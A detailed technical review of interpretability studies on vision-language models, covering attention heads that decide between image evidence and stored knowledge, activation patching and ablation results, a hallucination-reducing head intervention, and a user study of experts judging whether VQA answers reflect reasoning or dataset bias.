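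The user could ask the model for the colour of a green banana twice, once with the photograph and once with a sentence that describes the banana as green. If the model answers "green" from the sentence but "yellow" from the photograph, it can handle the question but fails to get the colour from the image or to use it. If it answers "yellow" both times, better vision would not help.

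## Heads that favour the image and heads that favour stored knowledge

A model asked for the colour of a green banana can answer "green" from the photograph or "yellow" from its training. Since 2025, much of the work on decoder models has treated such cases as conflicts between the image and stored knowledge, and has tried to identify the attention heads that determine which source the model uses. The two sources are easy to tell apart in these cases because each leads to a different word.

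### Recoloured objects and two questions

The Visual-Counterfact dataset shows everyday objects in their real colour and again in a wrong one, such as a blue strawberry. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues gave 467 of the recoloured images to five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They asked two questions about each image:

- "What color is this strawberry here?" The correct answer, "blue", comes from the image.
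- "What color is a strawberry usually?" The correct answer, "red", comes from stored knowledge.

All five models were 86% to 96% accurate on both questions when the strawberry was red, and on the first question when it was blue. When the strawberry was blue and the question asked for its usual colour, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to give the colour in the image.

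For the rest of the study, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the recoloured images for which a model had answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually" with a recoloured image (%) | Images kept out of 467 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 17.7 | 73 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 55.7 | 212 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7 | 80 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4 | 121 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6 | 177 |

### Activation patching and the restoration score

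Salazar and colleagues used activation patching to trace the route of image information, while Lietzow and colleagues used it to find the components that determine which of the two colours the model answers with. Lietzow and colleagues ran the model on the same blue strawberry with each question and saved its internal values. They then copied one component's output from one run (the source) into the other (the target), always at the last token before the answer. The component could be a single head, a feed-forward network, or the whole vector that a layer passes on.

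They measured the model's preference as the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the colour in the image:

$$\Delta=\text{logit}(\text{red})-\text{logit}(\text{blue})$$

The restoration score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied component accounts for:

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

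Suppose the target is the "usually" run, with a preference of +3 for "red", and the source is the "here" run, with −4. Copying one head's output from the source run into the target run changes the target's preference to −0.5. The score is (−0.5 − 3)/(−4 − 3) = 0.5, so this head accounts for half the difference. A score of 0 would mean copying had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean the preference for "blue" became as strong in the target run as in the source run. A negative score would mean copying the head's output made the preference for "red" stronger.

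In this example the answer also flips from "red" to "blue". Copying in the opposite direction with the same score of 0.5 would move the preference from −4 to −0.5, leaving the answer as "blue". Flip rates can therefore differ between the two directions just because the model's initial preference for one answer was weaker.

In one of the study's main results, copying the layer's whole vector from the "here" run flipped half of the knowledge-based answers. Copying from the "usually" run did not flip half of the image-based answers until 3 to 19 layers later. Lietzow and colleagues take this as a sign that the model answers from the image by default and adds stored knowledge later. Weaker knowledge-based answers could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the restoration scores, which adjust for the size of the difference, also rose earlier when the copy came from the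 "here" run.

Most of the increase in restoration happened within 7 to 16 consecutive layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way through the model.

### Ablating the selected heads

To select heads, Lietzow and colleagues averaged each head's restoration scores separately for each direction, giving a pair of scores per head. They found the line along which these pairs varied most and selected the heads more than two standard deviations from the mean along that line. "Promoting" heads move the answer towards that of the source run, and "suppressing" heads move it away.

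The selected heads make up 2.5% to 4.8% of each model's heads. The cut-off largely determines this share, so it is weak evidence that few heads are involved. If the scores were normally distributed, about 4.6% of heads would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, whatever the size of their effects.

Ablation is a better test. Lietzow and colleagues ablated all promoting heads at the last token and counted how often the correct answer changed to the competing colour. They also repeated the whole search with a different contrast, keeping the question the same and changing the colour in the image from the real one to the wrong one.

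| Model | Promoting heads found by changing the question | Knowledge-based answers flipped (%) | Image-based answers flipped (%) | Knowledge-based answers flipped, heads found by changing the image (%) | Image-based answers flipped, heads found by changing the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
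| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Without the heads found by changing the question, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Knowledge-based answers depend on these heads, while image-based answers hardly do.

The last two columns, however, show that in the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads found by changing the image mattered more for image-based answers than for knowledge-based ones. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the highest figure, 40.6%, is well below 68%, and conclude that image-based answers are sturdier under both contrasts. That is a fair reading of the sizes, but three of the five models evidently have heads that image-based answers depend on too, and a search that never changes the image is poorly suited to finding them.

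Lietzow and colleagues report no comparison with matched random heads. The low flip rates for image-based answers partly make up for this, since general damage should have affected both kinds of answer. But if the models are less confident in their knowledge-based answers, general damage would flip those first.

The effect was concentrated in a few heads in some models and spread across many in others. Ablating a single head in PaliGemma 3B flipped 58.7% of the knowledge-based answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating any single head flipped at most 9.4%, and 85.5% of the answers that flipped when all 21 heads were ablated together did not flip when any one was ablated alone. Ablating heads one at a time in that model would have missed most of the effect, as Kim and colleagues also found for naming objects.

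### Routing heads and writing heads

A head can affect the choice of colour by changing which information reaches the last token or by directly raising the logit of a colour word. To tell these apart, Lietzow and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between a head's output after "here" and after "usually". The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector would favour.

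In every model, a few heads in late layers had the image's colour among their 20 most favoured words in over 80% of cases. Lietzow and colleagues call these writing heads. Most of the other selected heads almost never favoured a colour word. Lietzow and colleagues call them routing heads, because they affect the answer without writing it.

These rates are for the colour in the image, so they show that writing heads favour "blue" more after "here" than after "usually", but not that any head supplies "red".

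In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads' share of attention on the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average after "here", which a user would see by comparing attention maps for the two questions. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image about equally after both questions, so the difference must lie in the content they drew from the tokens. Their attention maps would barely show that these heads matter.

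The routing heads may also be responding only to the wording of the question, which differs between the two runs. Ablating a head that only passes on the word "usually" would make the model describe the image, and so would ablating a head that retrieves the colour of strawberries. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that part of the asymmetry may come from how the model handles the two prompts.

The claim that these heads are sufficient to produce knowledge-based answers is also doubtful. Copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped between 26.9% and 74.0% of knowledge-based answers. But sufficiency has to be tested in the other direction, and copying from the "usually" run into the "here" run flipped at most 2.6% of image-based answers.

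### A conflict without an instruction

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, avoided the problem of the two questions by not telling the model which source to use. They took images from WHOOPS!, a collection of deliberately odd scenes, and had GPT-4o write a neutral, unfinished sentence for the model to complete for each image. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gives "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowers that to 17% and raises "sun" to 26%.

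They tested about 430 such images on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B and applied the logit lens to every head at the last token. For each model, they picked the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the usual word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the word from the image. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the knowledge-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

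To test whether these heads influence the answer, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the image attention of the image-favouring heads by $1-\lambda$ and the text attention of the knowledge-favouring heads by $1+\lambda$. By varying λ between −3 and 3, they could raise the share of cases in which "moon" scored higher than "sun" from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT, or lower it to 16%. In Gemma3, the share rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper gives as 18% in one place and 24% in another. Doing the same to 100 random heads had little effect.

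At λ = 3, the intervention multiplies the image weights by −2, so the head subtracts image information instead of ignoring it, which no ordinary attention map can do. The 74% refers only to which of two words has the higher logit. In LLaVA-NeXT at λ = 3, the usual word fell on average from third to thirty-first place among all possible next words, so the model would often have completed the sentence with neither "moon" nor "sun".

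The image-favouring heads seem to attend to the relevant part of the picture. Removing the 10% to 30% of image patches that they attended to most made the models favour the usual word much more often, while removing random patches had little effect. On 20 images, these heads in Gemma3 gave the patches showing the odd object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background, compared with 2.1 times in LLaVA-NeXT and about 1 for random heads.

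Ortu and colleagues also argue that the image-favouring heads work only when the image conflicts with stored knowledge. When they set these heads' image attention to zero at the last token, accuracy on POPE's questions about which objects are present stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3. But a model may normally use these heads to recognise objects even if it can also do so without them, as Salazar and colleagues found for the last token's attention to the image.

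Many of the same heads also appear in another kind of conflict. When Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on recoloured objects, using the sentence "The color of the strawberry is", 13 of the 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma3 were the same. Two random sets of 20 would usually share none or one. Of the knowledge-favouring heads, 10 of 20 were the same.

Lietzow and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, extending their tests from colours to odd scenes. They wrote "here" and "usually" questions for 42 WHOOPS! images, and their search found most of the same promoting heads as it had for colours, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Ablating the heads flipped 38.1% to 59.3% of knowledge-based answers, depending on the model, and 3.7% to 14.3% of image-based ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the difference between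 the two rates was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

### Heads that follow the question and heads that favour one source

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) offer a way to tell whether a head responds to the instruction. They paired images with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said, and multiplied one head's output at the last token by a number between −10 and 10.

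In Qwen2.5-VL, they found "router heads", which favour whichever source the question asks about, and "promotion heads", which always favour either the image or the caption. They used Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, to choose one router head, one head that favours the image and one that favours the caption. They then tested all three on other datasets with their outputs multiplied by 10.

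| Dataset | Question asks about | Unchanged model (%) | Router head × 10 (%) | Image head × 10 (%) | Caption head × 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC | caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| Bird colours | image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
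| Bird colours | caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

The image head and the caption head behaved consistently across datasets. The router head helped with both questions on Pascal VOC, but it made the model worse at reporting the bird colours given in captions. Scaling a single head in one model by a factor of 10 shifted accuracy by more than 30 points in some cases, although this pushes the head far outside the range it produces on its own.

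The same test would help interpret the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found. One could amplify them while asking the model "What color is this strawberry here?" If "red" became more likely, the heads would be promoting stored knowledge, but if "blue" became more likely, they would be responding to the question.

A caption is part of the input, so these heads may have nothing to do with knowledge from training. Hua and colleagues show that heads can determine which of two sources in the prompt the model reports, but bias exploitation involves a source outside the prompt.

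### Patching between two images

Both runs in activation patching should use ordinary inputs that differ in one respect. Earlier work on images created the second run by adding random noise to the image, and patching then found effects only in the last layers. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) instead used pairs of images that differ in one concept, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass, with a question that offered both as options. With these pairs, the middle layers mattered too, as they do when researchers change words in the text.

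Golovanevsky and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a decoder model, with BLIP, in which text attends to the image through separate cross-attention heads much like the VL-Transformer's vl heads. Some of BLIP's important heads detected or suppressed particular objects, while LLaVA's only suppressed outliers. They conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground the answer in the image, unlike LLaVA's self-attention heads.

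This gives some support to VisQA's focus on vl heads in its own type of model, and suggests that a user may find less of interest in a decoder model's attention maps. However, the gaze heads and retrieval heads in the Qwen models are a reason not to generalise from LLaVA-1.5 to all decoder models. The images were also ordinary ones that did not conflict with the model's stored knowledge.

### When stored knowledge wins

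The failure most similar to bias exploitation is answering from stored knowledge when the question is about the image. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this failure in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 recoloured images. A model fails if, for example, it answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana.

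At the final layer, the colour shown in the image had a higher logit than the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. This share was often higher in larger models. It rose from 58% to 87% between the 8-billion-parameter and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL.

To test whether the models fail because they don't encode the banana's blue colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes to read the colour from the internal state at different layers. The probes worked well even a tenth of the way through each model, and their confidence was almost the same for failures as for successes. The internal states for a blue and a yellow banana also differed about as much when the model failed as when it succeeded. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode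 the colour, but stored knowledge then overrides it.

Zhou and colleagues reached a similar but weaker conclusion for counting, where a probe recovered the true count in only about half of the failures. Colour is easier to read from an image than an animal's leg count, so both results could be right.

Many of the failures in this analysis may have been correct answers. In the smaller InternVL2, the usual colour had the higher logit for 212 of the 493 images, or 43%. But in the paper's later experiment, the same model was 83.6% accurate on 293 of these images before any intervention. If the model did answer many of the supposed failures correctly, it's no surprise that their internal states looked like those of the successes.

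Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the average gap between the two logits at the final layer predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across seven models. This is almost true by definition, because they count a success whenever the logit for the image's colour is higher.

They then used activation patching, copying the internal state at one layer from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying the state at all tokens flipped the answer from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. In most models, copying it at only the image tokens produced nearly all of this effect, while copying it at only the text tokens produced almost none. Copying it at only the last token flipped at most 1% of answers.

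This shows that the image tokens still contain colour information at that layer and that the model uses it. But replacing the image tokens of a blue banana with those of a yellow one is nearly the same as showing the model a yellow banana. It does not reproduce the failure, in which the image tokens encode blue but the model still answers "yellow". A more relevant test would start from a failure and look for a component whose replacement changes the answer from "yellow" to "blue".

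The result for the last token seems to contradict Lietzow and colleagues, who got large effects by patching only there. The discrepancy probably depends on whether the two runs contain the same image. If the images differ, later layers can read the original colour from the image tokens again and overwrite the patch. The image tokens contain nothing that would undo the patch if only the question differs.

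Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct failures by adding the average difference between recoloured and normal images to the internal state at an early layer, or by strengthening selected features there. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points at the best layer for each of three models. In InternVL2, the most successful variant corrected 14 wrong answers and made three correct answers wrong.

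### How stored knowledge differs from dataset bias

None of these studies directly shows which heads cause bias exploitation. Lietzow and colleagues kept only images for which a model answered both questions correctly, which excluded every case in which it wrongly answered "red" to "What color is this strawberry here?" The heads they identified help the model correctly give the usual colour when the question asks for it, but may or may not be active when it gives the usual colour by mistake.

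Their data would allow a direct test. Since the models were at least 86% accurate on the "here" question, each failed on at most about 65 of the 467 images. If ablating the promoting heads changed the answer from "red" to "blue" on those images, and ablating matched random heads did not, the promoting heads would be responsible for at least some errors of this kind.

Knowledge about the world also differs from the answer frequencies of a dataset. A model can learn that strawberries are red from many sources and express it in many ways. In GQA, "mirror" is usually the correct answer to "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", and a model could learn to link this wording to the answer without storing anything about mirrors. World knowledge and answer frequencies both lead to "yellow" for a banana, so tests with recoloured fruit cannot distinguish the two. A question set with an artificial regularity,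 such as the first option usually being correct, could separate them.

The conflict set-up is also limited because the restoration score compares the logits of two different colours. When the banana is yellow, the image and stored knowledge lead to the same word, as they do for most answers that come from bias, so the score is undefined.

The "vision by default" result also does not mean that bias exploitation is rare in current models. In Zhou and colleagues' counting test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar number. Lietzow and colleagues found that the same model usually gave the colour in the image, even when they asked for the usual colour. Whether the model uses the image or stored knowledge seems to depend heavily on how easily it can read the property from the image, and the colour of a single large object is among the easiest properties to read.

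### Causal route gating

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, tried to make models rely more on the image by changing heads while the model writes its answer. A decoder head's output is a weighted sum of values from the image and the text, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

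For each head, they estimate how much each part raises or lowers the log-probability of the model's next word. Measuring this exactly would require rerunning the model with each part removed in turn, so they use gradients to approximate all the effects at once. For yes/no questions, they estimate each part's effect on the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Suppose the model is about to write "yellow" for a green banana. One head's image part lowers the log-probability of "yellow" by 0.2, and its text part raises it by 0.6, so the head as a whole raises it by 0.4. Cheng and colleagues would multiply the text part of such a head by a number between 0 and 0.5. With a factor of 0.25, the text part contributes 0.15, and the head now lowers the log-probability of "yellow" by about 0.05.

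They apply this to the conflicting heads in which the image part has the smallest share of the total effect (0.2 out of 0.8 in the example). In heads where the image supports the word and the text opposes it, they reduce the text part by at most half. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on POPE, average of three settings (%) | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Captions that mention an object not in the image (%) | 52.8 | 34.2 |
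| Mentioned objects that are not in the image (%) | 15.9 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy on AMBER's questions (%) | 72.7 | 77.4 |

The captions still mentioned as many of the real objects as before, so the model did not avoid errors merely by describing less. POPE accuracy also rose by four to seven points in Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, each word takes 2.27 times as long to generate.

The method works, but the reason is less clear. Cheng and colleagues kept nearly all the gains when they reduced the text part only in the heads where it opposed the word. POPE accuracy was still 87.3%, and 35.2% of captions mentioned an absent object. This version left alone the heads in which text supports a word and the image opposes it, so most of the gains should have disappeared if they came from stopping text that overrides the image.

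Cheng and colleagues also explain why they don't select heads by the share of attention each gives the image. The weights over image and text sum to 1, so this share can rise because the text has become less relevant. If the exponentiated scores add up to 1 for the image and 4 for the text, the image gets 20% of the attention. Halving the text's total raises this to 33%, even though the image's total is still 1.

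Separating image from text does not necessarily separate evidence from prior knowledge, because text tokens can also carry visual evidence, as Salazar and colleagues found for spatial relations. Weakening the text part could remove that evidence, but scores on the position questions of another benchmark, MME, improved, so this may not be a serious problem in practice.

Cheng and colleagues do not expect the method to help when the image part and the text part share a bias. If a head takes only "banana" from the image and this makes "yellow" more likely, both parts support the wrong answer. The method then finds no conflict and leaves the head unchanged.

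## Judging a single answer, and how often experts judge correctly

A user has to combine several checks to judge a single answer, because each check alone is consistent with more than one explanation. Jaunet and colleagues designed VisQA so that users could pick a question, look at the model's top answers, inspect attention maps and then, if they wish, prune heads or ask further questions. The procedure below roughly follows that order and adds the controls that their examples lacked.

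### Five checks on one answer

The user should first check that the annotated answer is right, since Jaunet and colleagues list annotation mistakes among the causes of apparent errors. With the VL-Transformer, the correct answer must also be on the fixed list the model chooses from.

1. Look up how common the model's answer and the correct answer are for this kind of question. If a common wrong answer replaces a rare correct one, as in VisQA's 20% rule, the user can suspect bias. A common correct answer says almost nothing either way.
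2. Check whether the model received the object it needed. With a detector, go by the positions of the boxes and not by their labels. With a decoder model, crop the photograph to the object and ask again.
3. Search all the heads of the relevant kind for one that links the key word to the object. If there is none, note which objects the word is linked to instead.
4. Disable the heads found in this search, and then matched random heads. Record the new answer, how common it is, and how far the probability of the old answer fell.
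5. Ask a related question about the same image. Then ask the original question about an image in which only the relevant property has changed.

An attention link between the word and the object does not prove that the model based its answer on the object. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given altered images such as three-legged animals and modified car logos, attended to the altered details while producing its answer but still gave a wrong or biased count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) likewise reports that models often perceive the right evidence but fail to use it, and that highlighting this evidence during inference improves their answers.

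If the model contradicts itself when the question is reworded, this may be a sign of general fragility rather than bias in the original answer. *Evaluating VQA Models’ Consistency* reports that two accurate models, LLaVA and MM-CoT, often gave inconsistent answers after minor changes to the question. Rewording can also shift attention. In *Tinted Frames* (2026), yes/no and multiple-choice versions of a question drew less attention to the relevant object, and more to attention sinks, than the open version did. Changing an open question to a yes/no question may therefore be enough to weaken a link, so it is better to keep the answer format the same where possible.

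Altering the image gives the strongest evidence, because it directly tests whether the answer depends on the property in question. Someone who only wants to know that can skip the head checks, which are useful for finding where the process failed.

### Result patterns and verdicts

The table applies the checks to the question about the banana's colour. In the fifth column, the user repeats the question with only the banana's colour changed.

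| Model's answer | Banana in the input | Head linking "banana" to it | Answer after disabling that head | Answer when the banana is recoloured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green", correct | yes | found | "yellow" | the new colour | reasoning |
| "yellow", correct | yes | found | "yellow", less probable | the new colour | reasoning |
| "yellow", wrong | yes | none | not applicable | "yellow" | bias exploitation |
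| "yellow", wrong | yes | found | "yellow" | "yellow" | bias exploitation, if the colour was readable |
| "yellow", wrong | no | none | not applicable | "yellow", but correct once the banana is in the input | failed perception |
| "yellow", correct | yes | found | "yellow" | not tested | undecided |

A colour probe can test the condition "if the colour was readable". If the probe cannot recover green from the model's internal state, failed perception is the better verdict.

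Bias exploitation and failed perception can also occur together. A model that outputs "yellow" when the banana is missing from its input is relying on training statistics, but it has nothing better to use. The table calls this failed perception because a better detector would correct the answer. If the model still outputs "yellow" after the banana is added to its input, a better detector will not help, and the model needs different training.

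Many real cases will produce a combination of results that is not in the table. For example, the answer may change to match the new colour even though disabling the head had no effect, perhaps because another head supplied the same information. The verdict is still "reasoning", but the user has not found the heads responsible. If the image test gives mixed results, such as the right answer for a red banana but "yellow" for a brown one, the verdict is "undecided".

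### The hair dryer

The hair-dryer case doesn't fit any of these patterns neatly. When asked "What is the woman holding?", the transfer model answered "remote-control", and the checks gave the following results.

The frequencies are inconclusive. Jaunet and colleagues call "remote-control" a frequent answer, although it is outside the ten most common. These can both be true because VisQA counts the top 20% of answers as frequent. If the question had 100 possible answers, the fifteenth most common would qualify. But a model that simply repeated the usual answer would have chosen a more common one.

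The missing box for the hair dryer is good evidence that perception failed, but it doesn't prove that the transformer received no information about the object. A box around a hand holding a hair dryer probably includes part of the hair dryer, and the box's appearance vector may reflect that.

Most vl heads correctly linked "holding" to the hands, but some early ones linked words to the television and the knob. Jaunet and colleagues also attribute these word links to a vv head, but a vv map contains only objects. Their figure shows that head focusing on a knob.

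The switch to "cell phone" after pruning fits the idea that the model fell back on something people commonly hold when it no longer had the television as a cue. However, Jaunet and colleagues report no comparison with pruning random heads. A phone and a remote control are also both small handheld objects, so a rough representation of the hand could have made both answers likely before pruning.

Altering the image would help most here. If the user covered the television and the knob and the model stopped answering "remote-control", those objects must have contributed to the answer. The user could also draw a box around the hair dryer by hand and add the box's appearance vector to the input. If the model then answered "hair dryer", the missing box was the main problem.

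The existing evidence best supports the view that perception failed and the model inferred its answer from the rest of the scene. Jaunet and colleagues' first suspicion, that the model exploited a statistical bias, was also partly right. Inferring a remote control from a television relies on a regularity in the training data, much as the models tested by Lan and colleagues did when they reported a baseball glove that had been removed. But the model did use the image, and the most common answers became the model's top answers only after the pruning.

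### Six experts, six answers each

Jaunet and colleagues tested whether people can reach such verdicts with VisQA. They recruited six experts with experience building deep neural networks who had not worked on the project. Each joined a remote session that began with training on the tool and lasted two hours on average.

The experts then examined six image-question pairs with the transfer model, whose answers Jaunet and colleagues had hidden. For each pair, the experts predicted the model's answer and whether it would be correct, judged whether the model was reasoning or exploiting bias, and explained their decisions aloud. Jaunet and colleagues had chosen the pairs to balance correct and wrong answers, frequent and rare answers, and cases where the model seemed to them to rely on bias and cases where it did not.

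Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, a doctoral thesis, lists each expert's scores as shares. Converted to numbers of correct judgements out of six, they are:

| Expert | Would the answer be correct? | Which answer? | Bias or reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
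| Total out of 36 | 27 (75%) | 22 (61%) | 27 (75%) |

The thesis gives the first expert's first score as 0.6, which must stand for 0.67, or four correct judgements out of six. No share of six equals 0.6, and only four correct judgements bring the total to the reported 75%. The VisQA paper calls the 75% for bias or reasoning "precision", but the scores in sixths show that it is the share of all verdicts that were right. Precision would normally mean the share of "bias" verdicts that were right.

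If the 36 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 75% would run from about 59% to 86%. They are not independent, because all six experts saw the same six pairs, and a misleading pair could have misled all of them. In the extreme case, where the verdict depended only on the pair, there would be six independent judgements and the interval would run from 36% to 94%. The experts' scores differ, so this extreme did not occur, but the first interval is still too narrow.

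The experts' accuracy also varied widely. The third expert got all six verdicts on bias or reasoning right, while the fourth got three, the average for guessing. Someone guessing has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, so the chance that at least one of six guessers would do so is about 9%.

### What the 75% measures

Nobody knew whether the model had reasoned about any of the six questions. Jaunet and colleagues followed GQA-OOD and based their reference labels on how rare the answers were. In an earlier version of their paper, they specify that they compared rarity "with correctness". The experts were therefore trying to match a label based on the dataset and the model's output rather than on what happened inside the model.

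Under the GQA-OOD labels, a correct rare answer counts as reasoning. For a question with a rare answer, an expert who expects the model to succeed can therefore say "reasoning" and be right without seeing any sign of reasoning in the attention maps. Some experts evidently did not do this. The fourth expert, for example, predicted success or failure correctly for five pairs but judged bias correctly for only three.

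The other difficulty is that GQA-OOD labels correct answers "other/unknown" when they are frequent. If any of the six pairs involved such an answer, there was no reliable label for scoring the experts' forced choice between bias and reasoning. An expert could have correctly recognized that the model was only repeating a common answer and still been marked wrong.

A more reliable test would use models with known shortcuts. Researchers could train one model on data in which, for example, the first option is usually correct, and another on balanced data. They could then ask experts to tell the two apart, giving half of them VisQA and the other half only the questions, images and answers. Jaunet and colleagues report no group that worked without the tool, so their study cannot show how much the attention maps helped the experts.

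### What the experts thought of VisQA

The experts described VisQA as "well designed" and "complete". Two felt "overwhelmed at first" but gradually learned where to look. One said that filtering the heads by a link "speeds up the analysis", and one started with the first lv layer to check whether the model had everything it needed. Those who saw little use in the head statistics found them "hard to understand".

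They suggested two changes that would address weaknesses of the method. The first would let users switch quickly to similar cases: the same question about another image, a similar image, or a case in which the selected head has a similar attention pattern. Users could then check more easily whether a link was a coincidence. The second would draw each head at a size that reflects its influence on the answer, which the k-number does not measure.

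### Do attention displays help people predict a model?

Jaunet and colleagues compare their results with those in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). In that study, 280 crowdworkers predicted the behaviour of an older VQA model with attention over the image and the question. Each worker saw one question with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Depending on the task, workers predicted either whether the model would be right or exactly what it would answer.

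| Method | Success or failure (%) | Exact answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same prediction for a question | 58.3 | 31.4 |
| People without feedback during practice | 62.7 | 21.3 |
| People with feedback during practice | 75.8 | 51.1 |

In the first row, the prediction of success or failure is always "correct", and the prediction of the exact answer is the model's most common answer to the question.

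Learning from 50 examples helped, partly because people noticed the model's habits, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed. Adding attention maps, another kind of heat map or the model's confidence scores to the feedback made no statistically significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also warn that in their own trials they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

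The VisQA experts' 75% on success or failure therefore matches the score laypeople reached with feedback alone. Their 61% on the exact answer is higher than the laypeople's 51%, but with only 36 judgements the difference could be due to chance. The tasks also differed, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions with random images when testing the exact answer, so many questions did not fit their image. The earlier version of the VisQA paper describes their study as a negative result obtained with different tools, while the final version mentions only the similar scores.

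*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reports a more positive result for a different task. Participants ranked how well a model handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. The study tested two models, each with ten participants who saw attention maps and ten who did not. All participants saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities.

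For the BERT-based model, the final correlation between people's rankings and the model's actual accuracy was 0.921 with attention maps and 0.611 without. For the older model, it was 0.805 with maps and 0.757 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Attention maps may help people learn what a model is generally good at. This is easier than judging one answer, because people can average their impressions over 100 examples.

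*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested by computer whether the way attention is scattered over an image predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of attention clusters and −0.012 for the entropy of attention. A classifier trained on eleven attention features was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

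Focused attention did not always mean a correct answer, or scattered attention a wrong one. In one photograph, a dog on a surfboard wears a red collar. PaliGemma answered "no" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, even though the model's attention was among the most focused in the dataset. Attention was scattered for 22% of correct answers, often when the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

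These results should discourage users from trusting an answer because the heat map looks sharp. They are weaker evidence against carefully reading individual heads, because Mann and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and answer tokens, which can hide one informative head, and their two main measures don't measure whether the attention falls on the right object. A larger classifier that received the full spatial maps from every layer of LLaVA did better, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

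Agreement between repeated answers was a better predictor. Mann and colleagues had each model answer ten times with some randomness, and the share of matching answers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 78% to 81% of cases. When all ten answers agreed, 90.8% were correct. But agreement cannot distinguish reasoning from bias exploitation. A model that has learned to output "yellow" for every banana will give the same answer all ten times, and it will usually be correct because most bananas are yellow.

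### What limits the method today

The head checks require access to a model's weights, or at least to its internal values. A company that offers a model only through an online interface normally returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, so users cannot read attention maps or disable heads. A table of answer frequencies is usually unavailable too, because the training data are not public.

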